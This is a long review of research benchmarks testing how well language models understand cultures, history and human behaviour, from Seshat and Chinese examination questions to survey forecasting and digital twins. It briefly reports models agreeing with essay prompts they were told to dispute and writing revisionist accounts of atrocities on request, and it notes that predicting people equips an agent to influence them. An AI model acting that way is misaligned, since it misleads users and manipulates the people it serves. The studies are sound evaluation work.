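The researchers collected 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that models had written for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two models marked errors, and the researchers kept an error only if every person who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 passages with errors of culture or language. The researchers then asked ten models to find these errors.

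The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the passages a model marked that really were errors, with recall R, the share of the errors that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55, for an F1 score of 0.51 out of a possible 1. More than half of the passages it marked were not on the agreed list of errors, though the researchers say the list is incomplete, so some may have been real errors. The strongest models found no more than 31 per cent of the cases where a text left out essential cultural context, but they did much better on plain factual mistakes and bad grammar. Explaining the types of error to one model and giving it examples helped only slightly.

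The weakness of model judges matters for the other benchmarks because many of them use models to grade answers. In the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other seven models' explanations and gave them an average of 0.57 out of 2 for cultural accuracy, about ten times the 0.05 that the native speaker gave the same explanations.

Judges are more reliable when experts have already written down what to look for. In the Arabic study, each judge had a list of the points and errors that experts had identified in an answer, and only had to check for them. The best judge, GPT-5.4, was within about 10 percentage points of the experts on average. But all five judges were less accurate on questions about culture than on those about dialect, and four of the five scored answers too high overall. IndQA also gives its judge a list from experts, so its scores should be more trustworthy than those from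 a model judging without one.

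## How well language models reason about the past

We know about past societies only from what they left behind, and most of the people who left written records were not writing for historians. Researchers can't ask a Parisian of 1775 about the price of bread the way they can ask an Iraqi what Iraqis call their banknotes.

In the spring of 1775, crowds in and around Paris seized grain and flour because bread had become too expensive. Someone who states this is recalling a fact. A historian with a police report and a baker's complaint about the riots has a harder task, because she has to work out who wrote each document, when and for whom before she decides what to believe. A third task, representing the period, means saying what a baker or a woman in the crowd might have thought about the price of bread, in terms they could have used. Recall is factual knowledge of a society, while the other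 two tasks come closer to interpretive understanding.

Language models sometimes fail at each of these. If a model fails because it lacks information, a more intelligent one trained on the same text would probably lack it too. If it has everything it needs in front of it and still gets the answer wrong, its reasoning is at fault, and a more intelligent system might do better.

### Six hundred societies from memory

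Since 2011, scholars have been compiling the Seshat Global History Databank, a record of what experts know about past societies and how good the evidence is. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) turned 36,000 Seshat entries into multiple-choice questions about roughly 600 societies, mostly between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. A typical question is whether a certain society had writing at a certain time. The options are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. The two "inferred" options apply when direct evidence is sparse but indirect evidence points one way, so a model has to know how strong the evidence is as well as what it suggests.

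"Present" is the right answer to 47 per cent of the questions, so someone who always chose it would look fairly knowledgeable. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

B = ¼ × (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + c₃/n₃ + c₄/n₄)

Here n₁ is the number of questions whose correct answer is "present", c₁ is the number of those the model gets right, and the other terms are the same counts for the other three answers. Always answering "present" scores 100 per cent on one group of questions and zero on the other three, which averages to 25 per cent, the same as random guessing.

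Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 46.0 per cent, GPT-4o came second with 44.7, and the small Llama 3.1 8B came last with 33.6. The others were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two larger Llama models. Even when the researchers disregarded the strength of the evidence and scored only presence and absence, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the best model reached 63.2. Yet GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8 per cent on a widely used set of high-school world history questions.

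Most models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.0 per cent on Oceania and 42.6 on sub-Saharan Africa, against 49.2 on Latin America. But it scored only 44.4 on Europe, so the amount written about a region can't fully explain the scores. It did better on the distant past, scoring 55.3 per cent on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7 on the period since 1500 CE. Perhaps early societies are easier to guess about. Anyone told only that a village was Neolithic can infer that it had no coins or gunpowder, but the institutions of a 17th-century kingdom could have taken many forms.

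AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, a Stanford record of the results, lists no models newer than the original seven and gives their plain accuracy, which ranges from 39 to 53 per cent. By that measure, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama model did worse than answering "present" every time would have.

These failures seem to come mostly from missing information. The questions concern hundreds of societies that few people have written about, and a model can't work out by reasoning alone whether one of them had a particular kind of court. The test has no human scores for comparison, and an expert on ancient Rome might do badly on questions about the Chuuk Islands without her books.

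In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five other history tests and found that scores fell sharply when developers were less likely to have trained the models on the questions, when the subject was world history instead of Western history, and when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Hutchinson concludes that models recognise patterns well but cannot yet reason historically.

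The Igbo study found the same gap between choosing an answer and writing one. But this gap is weak evidence about reasoning, because people also find it harder to write about a society they have barely heard of. To test reasoning, researchers need to know whether the model had the facts.

### Questions from the imperial examinations

For over 1,300 years, Chinese emperors chose officials through examinations known as the Keju. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a much more detailed test based on the history of these exams. Historians wrote its 400 questions. Some ask for the meaning of a term or for facts, such as how inspections at the entrance kept Qing dynasty candidates from cheating. Others require an argument based on evidence. For the last 40, the model had to write an essay as a candidate of the time would have.

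The historians also listed what a good answer to each question should contain, producing 10,891 grading criteria, or about 27 per question, some of which count more than others. As in the test on Egypt and Iraq, errors lower the score, but here it can't fall below zero. The maximum score is 100.

The model DeepSeek-R1 decided which points each answer had earned. In a trial on 50 answers, its scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with historians' scores, which is fairly good. However, DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models being tested.

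Excluding the essays, no model scored as high as 30. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 28.1, DeepSeek-R1 26.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 26.7. GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.0, both in versions that reason at length before answering. Llama 4 Scout scored 2.7. All 18 models date from 2025, so stronger ones now exist. The marking also favours long answers, since a correct three-sentence reply can hardly cover 27 points.

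The table shows how often three of the models earned points of different kinds.

| Kind of point | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining concepts | 47% | 48% | 32% |
| Presenting facts | 26% | 25% | 13% |
| Reasoning from evidence | 27% | 38% | 21% |
| Overall evaluation | 49% | 46% | 26% |
| Weighing different viewpoints | 12% | 12% | 8% |

Nearly every model was weakest at weighing viewpoints, which Gao and colleagues take to mean that models can't resolve conflicts between historical records. They may be right, but only 97 of the 10,891 points tested this ability. Missing knowledge could also explain the low scores, since a model can't weigh two scholars' views without information about what they argued. The models were better at evaluating a subject overall than at supplying the facts needed to support an evaluation.

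Extra reasoning made little difference. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of models that work through a problem before answering, noted that researchers had not systematically compared them with ordinary models on history. Gao and colleagues' results allow a small comparison. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7 with or without extra reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.7 with it and 18.8 without, but GPT-5.2 improved from 11.1 to 14.1. If the models had known the facts and merely combined them badly, extra reasoning should have helped more.

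The comparison with historians also suggests that the low scores on ProHist-Bench come largely from missing or imprecise knowledge. About 20 history professors and doctoral students took the test, some from memory and some with books. The best models were competitive with them on questions that required an argument, but on terms and facts the models fell far behind the historians who had books. The models also showed signs of weak reasoning. Gao and colleagues found that most did not notice when a term's meaning had changed between periods, and that they often drew conclusions without a correct timeline to support them.

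The models did much better on the essays. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1, and nearly all the models met almost every requirement of classical form. Candidates had to follow strict rules, including which characters to avoid out of respect. A model can learn such rules from descriptions and examples, so writing a good examination essay doesn't require much insight into the candidate.

### With the documents at hand

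Gao and colleagues used software to search for relevant texts and add them to the question, which should help if missing knowledge is the main problem. Seven commercial models averaged 20.2 with these texts, less than the 23.1 they averaged when the prompt only told them to act as historians. The researchers attribute the lower score to the documents, because the collections contained few good ancient sources and the search often returned irrelevant fragments.

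Models do better when a historian chooses the source. *The leading AI models are now good historians* (2025), by Benjamin Breen of the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes three trials. In one, GPT-4o transcribed a passage of 16th-century Italian handwriting with about half a dozen errors, none of which appreciably changed the meaning of a word. Breen then gave o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, a page from a Mexican book of medical recipes without saying what it was. The model read most of the Spanish correctly and pointed out a detail Breen had overlooked, an object on the chest of a small figure. It suggested a heart or a medallion, though Breen thinks the man is a physician holding a medicine chest. It also suggested a date in the late 17th or early 18th century, but the manuscript is from the 1770s.

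In the third trial, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to find new interpretations of what the psychologist William James wrote about the statistician Francis Galton. Breen found o1's ideas well informed but predictable, about what a class of graduate students would suggest. He expects models to keep tending towards the middle of existing opinion.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, points out that Breen supplied the sources every time, whereas HiST-LLM tests a model's recall. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. But Breen didn't ask the models the same questions without the sources, so his trials can't show how much the sources helped.

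*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much language models improve with better access to sources. Its benchmark, HistBench, has 414 questions in 29 ancient and modern languages, many of them about manuscripts or images. GPT-4o with online search answered 18.6 per cent correctly, Grok 3 17.6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 15.0 per cent. The researchers then built HistAgent, which combines GPT-4o with tools for reading old documents, translating them, searching archives and examining images. It answered 28.5 per cent correctly on the first try. Since both systems used GPT-4o, poor access to the evidence explains about ten percentage points of the model's failures. The 71.5 per cent that HistAgent still got wrong could have come from poor access or poor reasoning.

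These models are old, and newer ones read documents very well. RISE, a benchmark of tasks on humanities data, includes typed and handwritten German index cards from the 20th century. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about 95 out of 100 for extracting the information on them, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90. But extracting the information is only the beginning of a historian's work, since the card may be wrong.

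### Which document came first

The history exam in the Matura, Poland's school-leaving examination, tests source analysis as well as recall. Every question except the final essay comes with texts, pictures, maps or tables, so a model that answers wrongly may have had much of the evidence it needed. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave the exams from 2023 to 2025 to eight models and had an experienced examiner check the marks. They tested an older and a newer model from each of four companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.20.

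Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent on the exam and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2 per cent, while students averaged 44.1 per cent. Every model would have placed in the top 6 per cent of students. The models may have trained on the exam papers and official answers, which are public. But memorised answers should have helped with every subject, and the models did worst on questions about 20th-century Poland, particularly the communist period.

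Weaker models also scored up to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history. The difference was negligible for the two best models, which may have learned more about Poland or reasoned better from the sources they were given.

Some of the mistakes were clearly errors of reasoning. For one question, the models had to identify the oldest of three documents from extracts. They recognised the documents, but several could not put them in chronological order. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 got a single point in one attempt, and the other four models got nothing. One of those four was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest overall score.

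In a similar question, six of the eight models ordered the sources by the events they described instead of by when their authors lived. Suppose a monk writing in 1480 describes a battle of 1410, and a merchant's letter of 1450 describes a wedding the week before. The letter is the older document, even though the battle happened before the wedding. Historians constantly need this distinction, because a writer like the monk has his information second-hand and may have reasons to flatter the winners. Trzoss and colleagues call the mistake "source decontextualization", meaning that the model treats a source as a plain description of the world, not as something a person wrote at a particular time.

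Trzoss and colleagues call another common mistake "temporal disorientation", in which the models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. They conclude that on the hardest questions the models had enough facts but lacked the ability to reason from within a period. That seems right for the documents, but thin knowledge could also explain the mistakes about the communist period, since someone who has read little about Poland in the 1970s will easily confuse it with the 1950s. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided both of the mistakes with documents, so they can't be a fixed limit of language models.

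The essays show that models can get high marks despite weak thinking. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum of 15. Some topics required an argument against a given statement, but the models tended to agree with it anyway. GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of these essays, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed as required in 78 per cent of them. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that argued the right side.

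### When a user wants a different version

This readiness to agree matters more when the subject is an atrocity. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated whole villages, while Soviet officials said nothing or called it a minor industrial accident. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues collected 500 such contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, a distortion that a government or political movement had promoted. They had five small or medium-sized models write about the events in 11 formats, such as a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the factual account.

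When requests were neutral, the failure rate on this test ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok 3 mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral 7B, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 mini in between. No more than 4.2 per cent of the failures endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often, the models left out the worst facts, softened them, or presented both accounts as equally valid. Short or ceremonial formats were the riskiest, and fact checks were among the safest.

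Some failures were simple ignorance or invention. When the researchers asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of 1957, one model described a burst dam that killed hundreds of people.

When the user asked for the revisionist version, between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent of the texts failed the test. GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate rose from 11.5 per cent to 80.7. Neither missing data nor poor reasoning explains the change, because the model had the same knowledge for both requests. It did what the user asked. A model's answers are therefore a poor guide to what it knows about a contested event, unless the question is neutral.

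No historians helped to write the accounts, and 84 per cent of the events came from seven countries. The judging was reasonably sound, since the models' majority verdict matched that of five people for 86 per cent of a small sample. But Ortu and colleagues did not test larger models, which might resist such requests more often.

### Writing as if it were 1884

A user may also ask a model to speak for people of the past without distortion, for example by writing as an American fashion journalist of the 1870s. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chronologic* with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous books and included works by women, a formerly enslaved man and writers published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. To check whether models had memorised the texts, they removed obscure names from passages and asked four models to fill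 them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

In one question, the model must say how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both views are authentic to the period, so sounding vaguely "Victorian" isn't enough to make an answer correct.

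Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. For open models, they could compare the probability a model assigned to the real historical answer with the probabilities it assigned to several wrong ones. Talkie, the historical language model with a cutoff of 1930, did best on this measure. It gave the real answer the highest probability in 39.5 per cent of the questions that involved filling a gap in a text and 24.9 per cent of those that called for a passage of period writing. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, did so in 10.8 and 8.8 per cent. Modern models can do worse than chance on this measure because they give a wrong answer in modern English a higher probability than a right one in old-fashioned English.

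Differences in training text explain much of this. A version of Talkie of the same size trained on web text scored 18.2 and 13.6 per cent. Further training on old texts raised a small Qwen model's score for filling gaps from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent. Still, Talkie led only slightly on the overall measure, which also accounts for the probability a model gave each answer. Underwood and colleagues don't consider any of the models reliable enough for research on how a period's language worked.

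The second method was to let the models write freely. Two Claude models compared the tested models' answers with the historical ones, so the study has no results for Claude. The table shows some of the scores out of 100. For period writing, the researchers set the scale so that real passages from the time would average about 90.

| Model | Filling gaps | Period writing | Knowledge and inference |
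|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (trained to follow instructions) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The ranking is nearly reversed. Talkie still beat GPT-4o at period writing, but it often failed to follow the instructions, and the newest commercial models did far better. Those models are much larger and have had much more training in following requests, so this isn't a fair test of training on old text against training on new. It does show that a model with extensive knowledge of later events can still write a passage that could plausibly date from 1884.

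Period writing remains the weak point, though OpenAI's models improved rapidly at it between 2024 and 2026. The tiny difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is not significant by the researchers' standard, which requires a gap of at least 11 points. When GPT-6 Astra writes for a particular year, a program that estimates dates from style usually places the text within about four years of that year. The models' writing is recognizable as imitation because it exaggerates. The dialogue has too many "thees" and "thous", and the women are too pious.

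In one experiment, GPT-5.4 received the right questions but the wrong social setting, so it answered as the wrong sort of person. Its score for period writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that the setting affected what it wrote. But the fact that it still scored 54.3 suggests that much of the score reflects competent old-fashioned prose, whoever is supposed to be speaking.

The models seem to know more about the period than their poor answers show. Underwood and colleagues took low-scoring answers and had the same model choose between its own answer and the real passage. Reasoning models chose the real passage 71 to 84 per cent of the time, and could often explain what was wrong with their own. They may partly have been recognising human writing, since nearly all the models write in a detectable style. If they were also recognising the period, they have knowledge that they fail to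 use when they write, like the models that know what colour pumpkins are in Japan but need a reminder. Underwood and colleagues suggest that more self-criticism may produce better historical chatbots than keeping knowledge of the modern world from them, and they cite Gadamer's idea that understanding the past brings its outlook together with our own.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model understands how most people in the past thought, because published writing comes mainly from the educated. A model that could pass for any author of 1850 might know little about how a farmhand of 1850 thought.

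### Two surveys of the same country

Opinion polls reach more people than books do, and since the 1980s researchers have asked the same questions in many countries. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) uses such surveys to test whether models can predict how attitudes change. It has 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, with each pair giving the answers to one question in one country in an earlier and a later year. Six models had to predict what percentage of people chose each answer in each year: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

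In 1996, 70.1 per cent of Bangladeshis in one survey thought that army rule was a very bad way to govern their country. By 2018 only 38.9 per cent did. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a test that looked only at the most common answer would have missed the change. Saha and colleagues therefore compared all the answers, using a measure of how far opinion has moved along the scale:

W = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ |F₂(i) − F₁(i)|

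Here k is the number of ordered answer options, and F₁(i) and F₂(i) are the shares of people in the first and second surveys who chose answer i or an earlier one. W is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if everybody has moved from one end of the scale to the other. In Bangladesh, the shares up to "very good", "fairly good" and "fairly bad" rose by about 12, 32 and 31 percentage points. These increases add up to roughly 0.76, and dividing by 3 gives a W of about 0.25, which the researchers class as a very strong shift.

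The models' predictions for the two years were usually too similar. Where opinion had moved noticeably, both predictions were closer to the same year's results in 80 to 87 per cent of pairs, and each was closer to its own year's results in only 9 to 15 per cent. The models usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly but underestimated their size. When the prompt didn't mention a year, the predictions best matched the most recent survey in fewer than half of cases, so a model's picture of a country's present attitudes may be out of date. Saha and colleagues mention a separate study by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, which followed whole countries on a two-dimensional map of values and also found that models captured only part of the change.

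The researchers wanted to distinguish not knowing about a country from failing to follow how it changed, so they first left out the quarter of questions on which each model's undated prediction was furthest from every survey. The models therefore knew something about the attitudes covered by the remaining questions. But a model could have read a lot about Bangladesh in one decade and almost nothing about it in another, so missing information may still explain many of the errors.

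The differences between subjects support this. The models predicted the direction of large changes in attitudes to family and personal life correctly 82 to 94 per cent of the time, but for democracy and social inequality they were right only about half the time. A forecaster can often get family life right by assuming that attitudes have become more liberal, as they have in many countries. Opinions about democracy depend more on events in a particular country, such as a coup or a stolen election.

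The models also did worse outside the West when opinion had changed a lot. In one of the two survey programmes, they predicted both years accurately for 35 per cent of such pairs in Western countries, but for only about 16 per cent in the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. Where opinion had been stable, they predicted both years accurately for 71 to 73 per cent of pairs in the West, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. A model can predict stable opinion using information from any year, but to predict a change it needs information from both years or a good theory of what happened in between.

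## How well language models predict and influence people

An agent that depended on people would have to forecast more than the average opinion of a country. It might need to know what an engineer believes about a fault, whether her colleagues will tolerate a shortcut, how voters will react to a new law and which argument would change a minister's mind. All of these require predictive understanding, which a capable agent would acquire if the instrumental argument is right.

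### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists' standard test of it in children, the false-belief task, goes back to a 1983 paper by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In a version used with language models, a girl finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model is asked what she believes is inside. The reader knows it's popcorn, but the girl has only the label to go by, so the right answer is chocolate. Children learn to answer such questions between the ages of about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

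According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 answered 93 per cent of these questions correctly, about as many as a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, then made small changes to the stories. When he made the bag transparent, so that the girl could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

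Kosinski later set a stricter test. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, each with variants in which the character knew the truth. A model solved a task only if it answered every variant correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the same as six-year-olds. In other tests from 2024, GPT-4 did as well as people on questions about false beliefs and better than them on irony.

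Since then, researchers have looked more at whether models use what they infer. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tested this with short stories. In one, Mary picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it correctly predicted whether she would pay or complain only about half the time. This resembles the failure of the models that could tell which country a user came from but still answered in the wrong units.

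In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), the model also has to act on what someone says. Suppose a man asks for the red box because he wrongly thinks his keys are in it. A helper who knows the keys are in the blue box should bring the blue one. On similar tasks, GPT-4 often chose an action without taking the speaker's belief into account.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these failures are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. But the problem Ullman found hasn't completely gone away. The 2026 survey reports that many openly available models still fail after a trivial change to a familiar task, and that accuracy drops when a question concerns what one person thinks another believes. The original stories are no longer much use for testing any model, because their text and the right answers have been public for years.

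### Reading in church

Language models are very good at predicting which everyday behaviours Americans find acceptable. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, made by combining 37 behaviours with 15 places or occasions. A group of 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 to 9 for appropriateness, and the models had to estimate each scenario's average rating.

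GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of them, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 per cent. The comparison favours the models, because the people gave their own opinions rather than guesses at the average. Someone with unusual views might have guessed it very well. Even so, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings.

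GPT-4.5 made some odd errors. It rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of Bibles and hymn books. It also rated waving to a friend in one's own room as fairly inappropriate. Different models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them wouldn't have helped much.

Some of the same researchers then extended this work to other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

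All four models underestimated the differences between societies. On average, their estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the survey results did. Their estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter. Within each scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey results across the 90 societies averaged from 0.23 for Claude to 0.33 for Gemini. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the results, and 0 would mean no relationship.

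Both studies tested GPT-5. It predicted American norms better than nearly all the American participants did, yet its correlation across societies was only 0.27. Both results are possible because societies agree about a great deal. Hardly anyone in any country approves of a fight at a job interview, for example, so a model that predicted only what people generally accept would do well in any one country without capturing how that country differs from others. The forty-customs argument was about those differences.

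The models estimated norms about kissing and flirting much more accurately than norms about talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about behaviour they consider vulgar than about ordinary behaviour, such as talking in a library. Asking in the local language helped slightly, but no model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. The estimates were also more accurate for richer and more developed societies, though most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for how typical each society's norms were.

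An agent also has to predict what happens after someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared people's expectations of how the offender and onlookers would feel and act with several models' predictions. The models overestimated how much people punish and intervene, while the humans preferred restraint. Openly available models overpredicted anger among onlookers by up to 27 percentage points. An agent relying on these predictions would often expect a quarrel when people would say nothing.

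### Experiments whose results nobody had published

Social scientists often test whether a message or policy changes what people think or do. They randomly assign people to receive it or not, and call the difference in outcomes between the two groups the treatment effect. Predicting that effect is harder than predicting an opinion, because the forecaster has to say what will change.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as different Americans would, some of whom had seen an experiment's message and some of whom had not, and used the difference between the two groups' average answers as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.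 It was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered those results.

Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still get their sizes wrong. A forecaster who always predicted exactly twice the true effect would have a correlation of 1. GPT-4's errors were partly of this kind. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the final version, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, that the model estimated effects at around twice their real size. He argues that a system that predicts people's responses does not necessarily understand their behaviour. He is right about interpretive understanding, but a system that can rank messages well by how effective they will be already has a form of predictive understanding, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence people.

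Language models' ability to predict study results seems to have appeared quickly. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported how well forecasts matched the results of a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

Survey experiments on Americans are the easiest case, since everything happens in text and in the best-documented society. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's forecasts correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and that it was poor at predicting how effects differ between groups such as men and women. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) achieved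 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, but accuracy was lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In a test on 319 field experiments described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 was about as accurate overall, but did worse outside the West and on questions of gender.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models more strictly. It gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their trials, and included only trials whose results first became public after each model's training data ended. The models had no internet access. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ended in April 2026, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May.

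Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. But most of the real effects were small, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would also have made small errors. The table gives the average squared error on the same 862 questions.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always no effect | 0.040 |
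| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39 per cent lower than the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models could also estimate their own uncertainty to some extent. They gave a range for each answer that was meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

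Vivalt had no human forecasters for comparison. Economists with detailed plans may also choose safer subjects, and forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions. The small improvement from Opus 4.6 to the much stronger GPT-6 Astra suggests that general ability no longer limits the forecasts' accuracy, though 21 papers are too few to be sure.

### Copies of individual people

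Several groups have trained or prompted models to behave like particular people. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced the best-known of these models, Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a version of Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

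Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified model of human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others objected that it doesn't think like a person at all. In one of their tests, it recalled a string of 256 digits, whereas people can recall about seven. Other critics replaced the instructions for a task with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur often still chose what the original participants had chosen, as if it hadn't understood the order.

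Centaur's defenders can fairly say that it wasn't trained on those tests. The results still matter, because a model that can predict choices only in familiar kinds of task would be of little use to an agent that kept creating new situations. Centaur is good evidence that a model can predict choices in psychology laboratories, but only weak evidence that it has learned why people make them.

Training data seem to matter more than model size for predicting human behaviour. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside its training data, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than the same model's had before this training, and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's.

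A "digital twin" is a model that answers as one real person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to make twins of about 1,000 Americans. On a large national survey, the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, which is a sensible standard because people aren't perfectly consistent.

Later results were less encouraging. In 2025 a team that included Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia of Columbia University compared people with their digital twins in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were models given only a person's age, sex and similar details. The correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was only about 0.2. A twin can be accurate without reflecting the individual, because if most people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees will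 usually be right. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so the twins had captured a little about the individuals.

### Forecasting the news

Forecasting wars, elections and new laws tests historical understanding, because a forecaster has to judge which past cases resemble the present one. Some papers have claimed that models match the best human forecasters on questions already resolved, but *AI forecasting in 2026* treats such tests with caution. Live tournaments use unresolved questions, so researchers can be sure that the model hasn't read the answer.

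The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the best AI systems. For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is roughly

S = 100 × ln(p_AI / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If a government falls after the Pros gave this a 73 per cent chance and the AI team gave it 60 per cent, the AI team scores about −20. The table shows its average score over the past two years.

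| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
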